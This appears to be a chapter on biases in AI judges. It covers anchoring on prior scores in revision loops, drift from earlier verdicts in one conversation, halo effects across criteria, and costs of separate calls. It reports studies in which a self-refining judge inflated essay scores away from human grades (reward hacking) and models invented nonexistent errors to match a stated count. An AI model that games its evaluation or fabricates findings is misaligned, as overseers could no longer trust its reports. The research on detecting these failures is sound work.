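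Rewards also affect whether forecasters follow the consensus. Users have a reason to follow it if a site rewards only accuracy. Estimize instead awarded points for beating Wall Street, and gave disproportionately large rewards for bold forecasts that proved right and similarly large penalties for those that proved wrong. This encouraged users to report what they knew that others didn't, even before the site began to hide the crowd's forecasts.

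A forecasting site can record each user's first forecast before showing them other people's forecasts, then let them revise it. The site can publish the average of the first forecasts, while users rely on their revised forecasts for their own decisions.

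## AI judges given a previous score for the same answer

An AI judge can see an earlier score for an answer before giving its own. This can happen in software that improves an AI system's answers, which often works in a loop. A model judge scores a draft, a writing model revises it if the score falls below a pass mark, and the judge scores the new version. The software keeps a record of earlier attempts and their scores, and that record can end up in the text the judge reads unless someone removes it. It can also happen when one program labels a message and sends both the message and the label to a second program for checking.

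### Twenty answers scored under three conditions

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured what such a record does to a judge. They took 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one decent but unexceptional answer to each. These 20 texts never changed. Judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

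- **No metadata:** the judge received only the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- **Revision note:** the prompt also stated that the answer was a revision.
- **Prior score:** the prompt contained the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The previous score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, but the prompt presented it as genuine. It was always below the pass mark because, in the loops the researchers had in mind, an answer that passes is not scored again.

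Eight models scored each text 100 times in each condition at each of four settings for output randomness. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a valid score. Because these scores cover only 20 texts, Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the variation between tasks. The table compares the prior-score condition with the condition that had no metadata.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
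|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

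Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although the difference for Llama 3.3 70B is too small to matter. The two rises in acceptance at the bottom could be due to chance. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Llama moved far more than the two larger ones. The two proprietary models, Claude and GPT-4.1, moved the most.

The effect on acceptance depends on how many scores are close to the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by less than a tenth of a point and Llama 3.2 3B's fell more than three times as far, but Gemma's acceptance rate dropped more.

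The average drop in score also varied by kind of task. It was only 0.05 for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds. Code may have more definite faults for a judge to check, but that is a guess, because there were only five texts of each kind.

Scores fell even when they had room to rise, so the drop doesn't seem to be only a result of decent answers already scoring close to 5. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose average without metadata lay between 3.0 and 4.5. Fifty of them fell, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

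### A pull toward the number, or an inference from failure

The paper's title calls this anchoring, like the pull of the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, but marking the answer down could also be a sensible use of information. Reading "prior score: 2.7" beside a note about a revision gives a judge reason to think that an earlier version of the answer failed, and revisions of failed drafts are probably worse than average. The Harvard reviewers who moved toward invented scores were in a similar position.

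Kapetanovic and colleagues ran two closer tests on GPT-4.1, each using a single text and prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The two tests gave conflicting results.

In the first, a piece of creative writing averaged 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The researchers also recorded how likely GPT-4.1 was to begin its score with each digit. Without metadata, the probability was 93% for a 5 and 7% for a 4. With a prior score, it was almost 100% for a 4, whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The drop seems to be a response to the information that the answer had failed, regardless of the prior score.

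The first digit is a coarse measure, though. If nearly every score began with a 4 and the average was 4.36, the scores must have had decimals, and the number shown could have moved a score from 4.2 to 4.5 without changing its first digit.

In the second test, which used a summary, the prior score clearly affected the new one. The average new score was 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with a prior score, and each extra point on the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. A straight line with that slope gives a new score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0, and about 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9, which is almost the same as the average without metadata.

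These results are close to what simple averaging would produce. Suppose the judge gives the prior score a weight *w* and its own opinion the rest:

new score = (1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × prior score.

For a judge's own score of 4.25 and prior scores that average 2.48, the formula with *w* = 0.27 predicts a fall of 0.48. The actual fall was 0.43.

Even if the judge's score clearly depends on the previous score, that doesn't prove the judge was anchored. A draft that scored 1.0 failed more badly than one that scored 3.9, and a sensible judge would take that into account. Showing a number unrelated to quality, in the same place and layout, would be more informative. Kapetanovic and colleagues say this comparison is still needed, because their third condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout.

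They also never tested a high prior score. Seeing a 4.9 should raise the next score if the judge averages in whatever number it sees, but not if it only penalises failed answers. An organiser therefore can't tell from their results whether a generous first score would inflate the next one.

Other experiments suggest that models can respond in both ways. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) put a statement about the total of two dice before a description of a shoplifting case. The total changed the average sentence implied by the answers of Jev, an AI decision model, even though the dice had no bearing on the case. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B ignored a suggested number on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, where it had no other information, it returned almost exactly the suggested number. This last result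 suggests that a prior score will matter most when a judge is least sure of its own view, as is often the case with creative writing.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work for the messaging company Infobip, also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. A small Llama model had labelled them earlier and got 219 right. GPT-4.1 then labelled them again.

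A second opinion should be most useful on the 222 messages that the Llama model mislabeled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, 23.0% when it was told only that this was a revision, and 11.3% when it saw Llama's wrong label.

GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as the Llama model on 65.8% of these messages without seeing the earlier label, and on 81.5% when it saw the label. Copying therefore added about 16 percentage points. Most of the repeated mistakes were errors GPT-4.1 would have made anyway, so hiding the label would not prevent them.

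The researchers attached one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, to each of the 219 messages that the Llama model had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without seeing a label, it switched 17 (10.2%) to the wrong label shown.

| GPT-4.1's verdict on the 219 messages | No label shown | Wrong label shown |
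|---|---|---|
| Correct | 167 | 150 |
| The wrong label attached by the researchers | 25 | 41 |
| Anything else | 27 | 28 |

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the judge choosing the label it was shown. A judge that had only inferred that an earlier attempt had failed would have no reason to favour that label, and might even avoid it. This is stronger evidence than the results with numerical scores that the content of an earlier verdict sways a judge, but it comes from one model and one company's proprietary messages.

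### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

If a prior score is hard to remove, an obvious alternative is to tell the judge to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried an explicit warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. Separately, they tried asking the judge to work through each criterion, with evidence, before scoring. They tested both on GPT-4.1 with the summary from the second test above:

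| Instruction | Average without metadata | Average with a prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither reduced the difference. Step-by-step reasoning made it larger, and the new scores rose by 0.51 points for each additional point in the prior score, up from 0.27. Step-by-step reasoning also used 18% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

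With the warning, GPT-4.1's scores no longer depended on which prior score it saw, but they were still almost half a point lower than when it saw none. The warning raised the average with a prior score from 3.82 to 4.04. It raised scores by a similar amount when there was no prior score, so an organiser who looked only at the first increase could mistake it for a partial cure.

On the messages, the warning worked better. These are the results for the 219 that the Llama model had labelled correctly:

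| Instruction | Accuracy, no label shown | Accuracy, wrong label shown | Correct verdicts that flipped to the label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 (10.2%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 (13.4%) |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |

With the warning, showing a wrong label had no net effect on accuracy, with an interval of about five points either way. Seven correct verdicts still flipped to the label shown, so seven wrong ones must have become correct to keep accuracy the same. Some of the 17 flips without a warning may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

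The warning worked less well on the messages that the Llama model had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them when it saw no label and 22.5% when it saw the wrong one. With step-by-step reasoning, it corrected 36.9% without a label, but again only 22.5% with the wrong one. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either instruction in general, which seems right because their numerical test used a single summary.

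Telling a model to ignore information can also push its answers further from what it would have said without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured the distance in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a yes) between answers to versions that mentioned race and gender and versions that didn't.

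For GPT-4.1, the average distance between individual decisions and blind ones was 3.85 with no instruction. It rose to 4.64 when the researchers told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided if it had not known them. The instructions still reduced the average advantage of some groups over others.

Giving the model the answer of a second copy that had seen only the redacted text did work, and both models mostly adopted that answer. When the information to hide is a prior score, an organiser can delete that line from the judge's prompt and use the resulting answer directly, without running a first copy that sees the score.

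### Why loops reinforce an early verdict

A revision loop sends back only the answers that failed, so a wrongly accepted answer is never scored again. A wrongly rejected answer returns to the judge with a low score attached. If that score lowers the next one, the judge is more likely to wrongly reject the answer again.

How long this lasts depends on which explanation of the GPT-4.1 results is right. Suppose an answer deserves a 4.2, the pass mark is 4, the judge mistakenly gives it a 3.0 the first time, and the revisions don't change its quality. The table compares a judge that gives the last score a quarter of the weight with one that takes 0.4 points off any answer that has failed before.

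| Round | Judge that averages in the last score | Judge that marks down failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 4.13 (passes) | 3.80 |
| 4 | – | 3.80 |

With averaging, the first mistake shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and the answer passes after two unnecessary revisions. With a fixed deduction, the answer never passes, however long the loop runs, because it would have to deserve at least a 4.4. These results are only calculated from effects of roughly the size Kapetanovic and colleagues found. They scored fixed texts in separate calls and never ran such a loop.

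Extra rounds can make reports worse as well as cost money. In *ASTRA* (2026), a judge could send reports on support tickets back for up to five rounds. It approved 6.8% of 987 reports immediately, while 68.3% went through all five rounds. The reports that used every round became slightly more complete, but their technical content got worse. *ASTRA* attributes the long loops to difficult tickets, and its figures don't show whether early scores played any part.

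Scores can also drift upward over repeated rounds of judging and rewriting. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 both rewrite and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge could see earlier rounds. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version without that history, and so did three human graders, none of whom saw two versions of the same essay.

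The judge in the loop scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did, and its scores stayed high in the last round even as the human scores fell. The copy that saw one essay at a time gave scores that stayed close to the human scores. Since both copies were the same model and scored the same essays, the history must have caused the difference.

Besides scores, that history included the judge's own advice, followed by a version written to satisfy it, which is a good reason to expect an improvement. The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even if the judge saw more. Pan and colleagues suspect that sharing the same history leads the author and the judge to misread the scoring guide in the same way. The problem was milder in GPT-4.

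A system that repeatedly scores and revises an answer can use earlier feedback without showing it to the judge. In *RubricRefine* (2026), which repairs computer code before running it, the scorer receives only the current code and a list of requirements. The model that rewrites the code gets the previous version and the scorer's detailed comments. At the end, the software chooses the version with the best score.

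The judge still needs to see the requirements. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested repair loops in which the judge could not see the requirements for the answer. Revising answers based on its reports made them slightly worse on HaluEval, a test of whether models make things up. When the judge was given the requirements, the revisions improved answers with Claude Haiku as the judge, but not with a Gemini model.

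Fresh scoring in every round also has the drawback of giving a poor answer repeated chances to pass. If the answer has a 20% chance of passing each time, and the scores are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. Showing the judge an earlier low score would make that less likely, but averaging several blind scores in each round is a better safeguard, because it makes a lucky pass rarer without carrying over an early mistake.

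### Scores attached to examples

Many prompts illustrate the scale by showing the judge a few other answers with their scores. Those scores can influence the judge's own score. Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed this while testing a financial advice assistant, when adding a single example worth 4 points shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

They then gave five judge models a sample answer to the same question, labelled with a score from 1 to 5. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give similar scores to the answer they were judging. When it was 5, their scores no longer clustered around the label, and agreement with human graders was highest. The full-mark example still changed 35% to 49% of scores compared with no example. Much of that influence was evidently useful, probably because the sample showed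 the judge what a good answer contained.

The mix and order of examples also affect scores. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) had Llama models grade answers from short structured interviews. Giving the models one low, one medium and one high example worked best. On one question, this raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.215 without examples to 0.363. With four or more examples, the models' scores leaned heavily toward the last example's score.

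Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that example verdicts swayed an AI judge in only one direction. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, read four examples with yes-or-no verdicts, then decided whether answers about videos were correct. The answers stayed the same while the examples changed. The table gives the share of 200 answers that the judge accepted in each of two test sets.

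| Examples with a "yes" verdict | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two versions) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| *Human verdict* | *56.5%* | *63.5%* |

Mostly favourable examples made the judge far too lenient, while mostly unfavourable ones had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance and that the favourable examples reinforced this. But only one group of examples was mostly favourable, and it also contained a different mix of questions. The researchers argue that the mix is unlikely to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. That is plausible, but it still needs to be tested with matched questions.

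The same Llama model's judgments barely changed when Kapetanovic and colleagues showed it a low prior score. Evidently, one kind of visible score can barely affect a judge that is very sensitive to another.

Scored examples can also be harmless or even help slightly. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked GPT-5.4 to score four answers to each of about 1,750 questions and counted how often the best answer received the highest score. Adding one scored example to the prompt raised this rate from 71.7% to between 72% and 74%. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised it to 81.5%, and adding an example then made almost no difference.

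Their measure would miss some of the harm that the other studies found. All four answers came with the same scored example, so if it lowered all four scores by half a point, the ranking would not change. Scored examples are therefore safer for choosing between answers than for deciding whether one answer passes.

### Tests on newer models

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight judges, all from 2025 or earlier. Experiments on newer models have mostly used other kinds of numbers.

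Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages and told them how many to expect. For each passage, one prompt overstated the true count by two and another understated it by two. Between these prompts, which were four errors apart, the number of errors reported differed by 3.3 for GPT-5.4 and 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

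The models invented some of the extra errors. When the older GPT-4o was told that a passage with four errors had six, it listed one real error and five that didn't exist. Giving models the true number made their totals look much more accurate but barely improved their corrections. However, the prompts stated the number as a fact, so the models may have been following instructions. Gemini's small response to the stated number isn't clear evidence that it judged independently, since it found too few errors whatever it was told.

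*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with numbers that were either 1.5 times the correct answer to a factual question or the correct answer divided by 1.5. When the prompt said the number came from a random generator, it barely affected these models' estimates, but the small open model Qwen3 8B followed it almost completely. The test was fairly easy for the stronger models because they already knew many of the answers.

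Jhang also asked models how likely one of two options was to be better for someone making an everyday decision. Labels that the prompt described as random often had little effect, but a recommendation from an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances moved every tested model's estimates by more than five percentage points. A prior score in a revision loop is closer to the adviser's recommendation than to a random label, because the prompt presents it as a judge's assessment of the work.

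## AI judges that score many items or criteria in one conversation

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judges a prior score for the same answer, which an organiser can delete from the prompt. Leakage is harder to notice when the earlier verdicts concern a different item or criterion. A judge that reviews 50 pieces of code in one conversation has its first 49 verdicts in context when it gives the last. A judge that scores an essay for clarity, accuracy and style in one reply has written two scores before the third. In both cases, the judge produces its next verdict from text that includes its own earlier ones, even though nobody has shown it another rater's opinion.

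### Up to fifty verdicts on other items

In *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested how much such a history matters. Twelve models answered three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each kind had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline.

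The models judged every item alone, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions and answers about other items. The verdicts in these histories were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote the histories, with correct verdicts, but presented them to each model as its own earlier answers. With ten repetitions per condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

The average shift was about five percentage points. Temkit also reports it as Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual results vary. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 32 points, so d was 0.17 in size, and researchers usually call anything around 0.2 small. (Temkit gives d a minus sign, whose meaning turns out to be a problem.)

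Many verdicts can change even when the average effect is small. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the majority verdict over ten repetitions differed from the majority verdict when the model saw the same item alone. The share was 29% for code and 6% for meals. A few of these verdicts would have flipped on a rerun anyway, although models that saw an item alone gave the same answer about 97% of the time.

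The history mattered most on items where a model's answers were inconsistent. The effect was d = −0.15, or about 4 points, on items where a model had given the same answer all ten times, and d = −0.36, or about 14 points, where its answers had been most evenly split. Organisers can't easily pick out the inconsistent items in advance, because the models were still unanimous 79% of the time on items that Temkit classed as borderline.

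The average shift was the same after 5 verdicts as after 50, so starting a new conversation every ten items would probably do little to reduce it. Temkit did not test histories of fewer than five verdicts. The result is also an average over many models and may not hold for each of them. In a follow-up on code, the small model Llama 3.2 3B became 4 to 13 points more likely to answer "yes" as the history grew from 5 verdicts to 50.

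Ten of the twelve models shifted significantly. GPT-4.1 Nano shifted the most (d = −0.34), while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted less (d = −0.17 for both). Temkit collected most of the data in March 2026, and newer judges may react differently.

### Toward "no" or toward "yes"

Histories of mostly "no" moved an item's verdicts more than histories of mostly "yes" did, by an average of 16.9 points versus 11.1, ignoring direction. Temkit describes this as a pull toward "no" and reports that even balanced histories pushed models that way. But the formula in *AMEL* implies the opposite.

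Temkit scores each shift as the probability of a target verdict after the history, minus its probability when the model sees the item alone. The target is "yes" for histories of mostly "yes", and "no" for the other two. A negative score for those two should therefore mean that "no" became less likely.

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Direction as Temkit describes it | Direction by the formula |
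|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −11.3 points | toward "no" | toward "yes" |
| Balanced | −10.1 points | toward "no" | toward "yes" |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 points | toward "yes" | toward "yes" |

The examples in *AMEL* support the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five forum comments ten times out of ten when it saw them alone, but accepted all five every time after a history of mostly "no". Temkit also measured the probability that two models would begin an answer to a code question with "yes". That probability rose for both models, whether the history was mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

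If the formula is right, any history of verdicts made the judges more lenient, and a run of rejections had the largest effect. The average shift would then be about nine points toward "yes", because the last row partly cancels the first two in the five-point figure. The size of the effect is better established than its direction, so an organiser shouldn't try to correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

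Two follow-ups on code, with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, help narrow down the cause. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts with 50 trivia questions and answers, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama, so most of the shift came from earlier verdicts rather than from the length of the conversation alone.

In the other, Temkit placed five mostly "no" verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced conversation of 50 turns. The shift was 36 to 39 points in all three cases, but 50 balanced verdicts had already produced an average shift of about 38 points in the same two models. The five verdicts may therefore have added nothing, although Temkit concludes that five one-sided verdicts are enough to cause the shift in any position.

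These results come from one author and 63 test items, and five outside raters agreed only moderately on which items were borderline. Temkit's software also couldn't read 7% of the answers as a yes or a no, often because the model had replied that it depended. Counting all of those answers in the way that most weakens the result would give a d of −0.03, and counting them all the other way would give −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the true size of the effect could be well above or below the reported figure.

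### Good documents that make the next ones look worse

A judge that becomes more lenient after a run of rejections would fit an older finding from search engine testing, in which people score how well each document answers a query. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues found that people who first saw irrelevant documents scored later ones more highly. Researchers call this threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the standard for the rest.

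Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, looked for the same effect in language models. They took ten queries, such as how long a flea's life cycle lasts, and built batches of documents that human assessors had scored for relevance from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either all highly relevant (3) or all irrelevant (0), followed by four or eight documents scored 2, which were the same in both versions. The model read the whole batch and scored every document in one reply.

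These are the average scores for the shared documents over the ten queries, in the shortest and longest batches:

| Judge | 4 relevant first | 4 irrelevant first | 8 relevant first | 8 irrelevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

GPT-4 scored a document more than half a point lower, on a scale of only three points, because of the documents placed before it, which is the reverse of anchoring. The effect reversed slightly for the larger Llama model in the longest batches, and it mostly disappeared on one query, about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation. An organiser therefore can't assume that a strong document always lowers the scores of those that follow it.

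The models are old, and the experiment has no baseline because no model scored the shared documents alone. GPT-4's scores came closest to the human scores after irrelevant documents. Relevant documents may have made it too harsh, or it may have been too harsh anyway and the irrelevant documents happened to offset that. The judge also read every document before it wrote its first score, so the documents themselves may have set the standard. If they did, deleting the earlier scores would not be enough.

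One proposed remedy is to have the model imitate someone less prone to bias. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave three models ten personalities. Acting agreeable reduced the priming effect in all eight batch designs for two Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. They did not check whether any personality made the scores more accurate, so this is a poor substitute for separating the documents.

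### Several criteria in one reply

AI judges often score several qualities of an answer at once. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a judge prompt that asks for accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness scores in a single reply. Psychologists have known since 1920 that a human rater's overall impression affects the scores they give for separate qualities, which is called the halo effect. A language model could also show this effect because the scores it has already written are part of the text it uses to produce the next one.

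In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries in one reply for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, so the second score added almost no information. The correlation between human experts' scores was only 0.315. The paper doesn't give GPT-4's correlation when it scores each quality in a separate reply, so we can't tell how much of the 0.979 comes from scoring them together. GPT-4 might be unable to tell the two qualities apart even in separate replies.

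Their other experiment isolates the effect of order. They had GPT-3.5 score coherence first, second, third or fourth, and measured how similarly its scores and the experts' ranked the same items. Agreement was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. Scoring other criteria first apparently made the coherence scores agree slightly less with the experts'.

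Padolsey reports a similar drop in scores in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*. Judges scored a criterion such as clarity about 3.5% lower when it came last. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity and 4 when it scored other criteria too, but that is a single case.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most direct test of separate calls. Six inexpensive models scored 125 Brazilian student essays on five official criteria, either all in one call or in a separate call for each criterion. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between an essay's criterion scores that remains after a statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. With separate calls, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

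The remaining 0.16 cannot come from scores in the same reply. It presumably reflects the same model reading the same essay, much as two isolated raters can share an error. If we treat both figures as correlations between errors, Kish's formula for the effective number of raters gives a rough estimate of how much separate calls help. Five scores from one call are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.31), or 2.2 independent scores, and five from separate calls are equivalent to 3.0. This probably overstates the benefit of separate calls, because they also vary at random, and random variation lowers correlations without adding information.

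When Sunkavalli compared AI judges with two trained human raters on the same English essays, the median judge showed less halo than either human. Sunkavalli had first found the opposite when the judges and humans scored different essays on different scales, and regards the question as open.

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, and the evidence that separate calls improve accuracy is weaker. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared separate calls with scoring everything in one call, using 1,021 human-labeled items from seven benchmarks. They tested three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of items, for 27 comparisons. Accuracy was the same to within five points in 16 comparisons, a single call was clearly better in two, separate calls were clearly better in two, and seven were inconclusive.

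Both of the clear gains for a single call, about six points each, were on essays by people learning English. All three judges had been too harsh on these essays, and the single call made Luna and Gemini somewhat less harsh. These two gains are also the only differences in the main test that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Scoring criteria together did change individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of criteria than when it scored them separately, while sending the same combined request twice changed only 14%. For Gemini, the figures were 12% and 7%. The extra changes seem to have helped about as often as they hurt, and some may be due to the eight days between the two sets of runs.

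Scoring each criterion in a separate call is most useful when someone will read the individual scores, for instance to tell a student that the argument is strong but the grammar is weak. If only the total matters, there is much less reason to do this.

### What each arrangement costs

Suppose an organiser has 100 items to score on five criteria each.

| Arrangement | Calls | What can still influence a score |
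|---|---|---|
| All items in one request | 1 | Other items and other criteria |
| Three such requests, each in a different order | 3 | The same, but an item's neighbours vary |
| One running conversation, one item per turn | 100 | Earlier items, their verdicts and other criteria |
| Fresh conversation for each item | 100 | The item's other criteria |
| Fresh conversation for each item and criterion | 500 | Neither |

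Temkit writes that organisations run many items through one conversation to save tokens. A single request for everything does save them, but a running conversation usually doesn't, because providers charge for the whole conversation again at every turn. Take 50 items of 300 tokens each and instructions of 1,600 tokens, and ignore the judge's answers. The number of tokens the judge has to read is:

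- one request for everything: 1,600 + 50 × 300 = 16,600
- 50 fresh conversations: 50 × (1,600 + 300) = 95,000
- one conversation of 50 turns: 50 × 1,600 + 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 462,500

Many providers offer prompt caching, a discount on text that repeats the opening of a recent request. Temkit lists the loss of this discount as a cost of fresh conversations, but separate calls can share it if they begin with the same instructions. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, 80% of Luna's input tokens came from the cache when it scored one criterion per call. A running conversation also gets the discount, but it costs more because it contains the accumulated history as well as everything in the fresh ones. Using a fresh conversation for each item also keeps earlier scores from influencing later ones.

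Separate calls for each criterion cost more, though less than the number of calls suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests and paid between 1.23 and 1.82 times as much. Input tokens roughly tripled, but output tokens, including reasoning, made up most of the bill and rose by only 40 to 50%. The extra cost rises with the number of criteria. For dialogues with about ten criteria each, the bill for Gemini was 2.5 times as high.

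The cost might be reduced further. Each request gave the criterion before the item, so the calls for one item shared little opening text beyond the instructions. If the item came first, later calls could reuse its text at the discounted price, though Rao and Callison-Burch did not try this.

Randomizing the order is the easiest remedy, but it removes the least bias. It prevents an item from always following the same strong or weak items, and averaging an item's scores over several random orders evens out the effect of what came before it. But it can't remove a bias that appears whatever the earlier scores were, such as the shift Temkit found after balanced verdicts.

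Temkit tested mixed order by having three models judge all 21 items of each kind in one conversation, this time with their own verdicts as the history. When good and bad items were interleaved, scores averaged 11.6 points lower than in fresh conversations. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, scores averaged 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Temkit recommends interleaving because the share of "no" verdicts climbed from 7% to 100% in the sorted order. But the later items were worse, so a judge with no memory would have produced much the same climb. The experiment is therefore weak support for mixing, though it doesn't show that sorting is safe, because shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the sorted order.

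If an organiser has to batch items, the best compromise is probably to judge the doubtful ones again in fresh conversations. Earlier verdicts sway these items most, and there may be few enough of them that the extra calls cost little. Temkit suggests finding them by the probability the model assigns to its verdict.

### When the comparison is the task

The judge has to see several items together when the task is to compare them, such as deciding which of two answers is better or which three of 20 designs should go forward. If it scores each item alone, many may get the same score, leaving no way to choose between them.

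*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes how AI judges ranked financial advice from several models. The judges saw all the answers to a query in one list, without the models' names, and ranked them separately for accuracy, plausibility and relevance. The researchers shuffled the list independently for each ranking and averaged the results. This method lets judges compare the answers while limiting how much an answer benefits from its place in the list or its rank on another criterion.

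The shuffling is necessary because an answer's position affects judges' verdicts. In Padolsey's tests of eight models, judges chose the answer labelled "Response B" about 61% of the time. A simple safeguard is to show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and count a win only when the verdict stays the same.

A comparison can only rank the items the judge saw, and the best of five poor answers is still poor, so a judge that decides whether an answer passes should see it alone. Items should also be scored alone if they would otherwise go into different batches and people will later compare their scores. An average essay could get a lower mark in a batch of excellent essays than in a weak batch, and nobody could tell from the final list of marks.

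## AI judges told what others think, or set to discuss

In the cases so far, an AI judge saw earlier verdicts as a side effect of how the work was arranged. Some designers show a judge other opinions on purpose, hoping they will help. The judge may read a discussion among several models before rating its outcome, or have to defend its verdict against a critic. In the simplest version, researchers test the judge by showing it one sentence about what most people prefer.

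### A sentence about a majority

Bandwagon bias is the tendency to follow a supposed majority. The standard test resembles Asch's experiment, but with a statistic in place of the group. A judge picks the better of two answers, then picks again after the researchers add a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". The answer described as more popular is usually the worse one, so a judge that follows the supposed majority makes a mistake.

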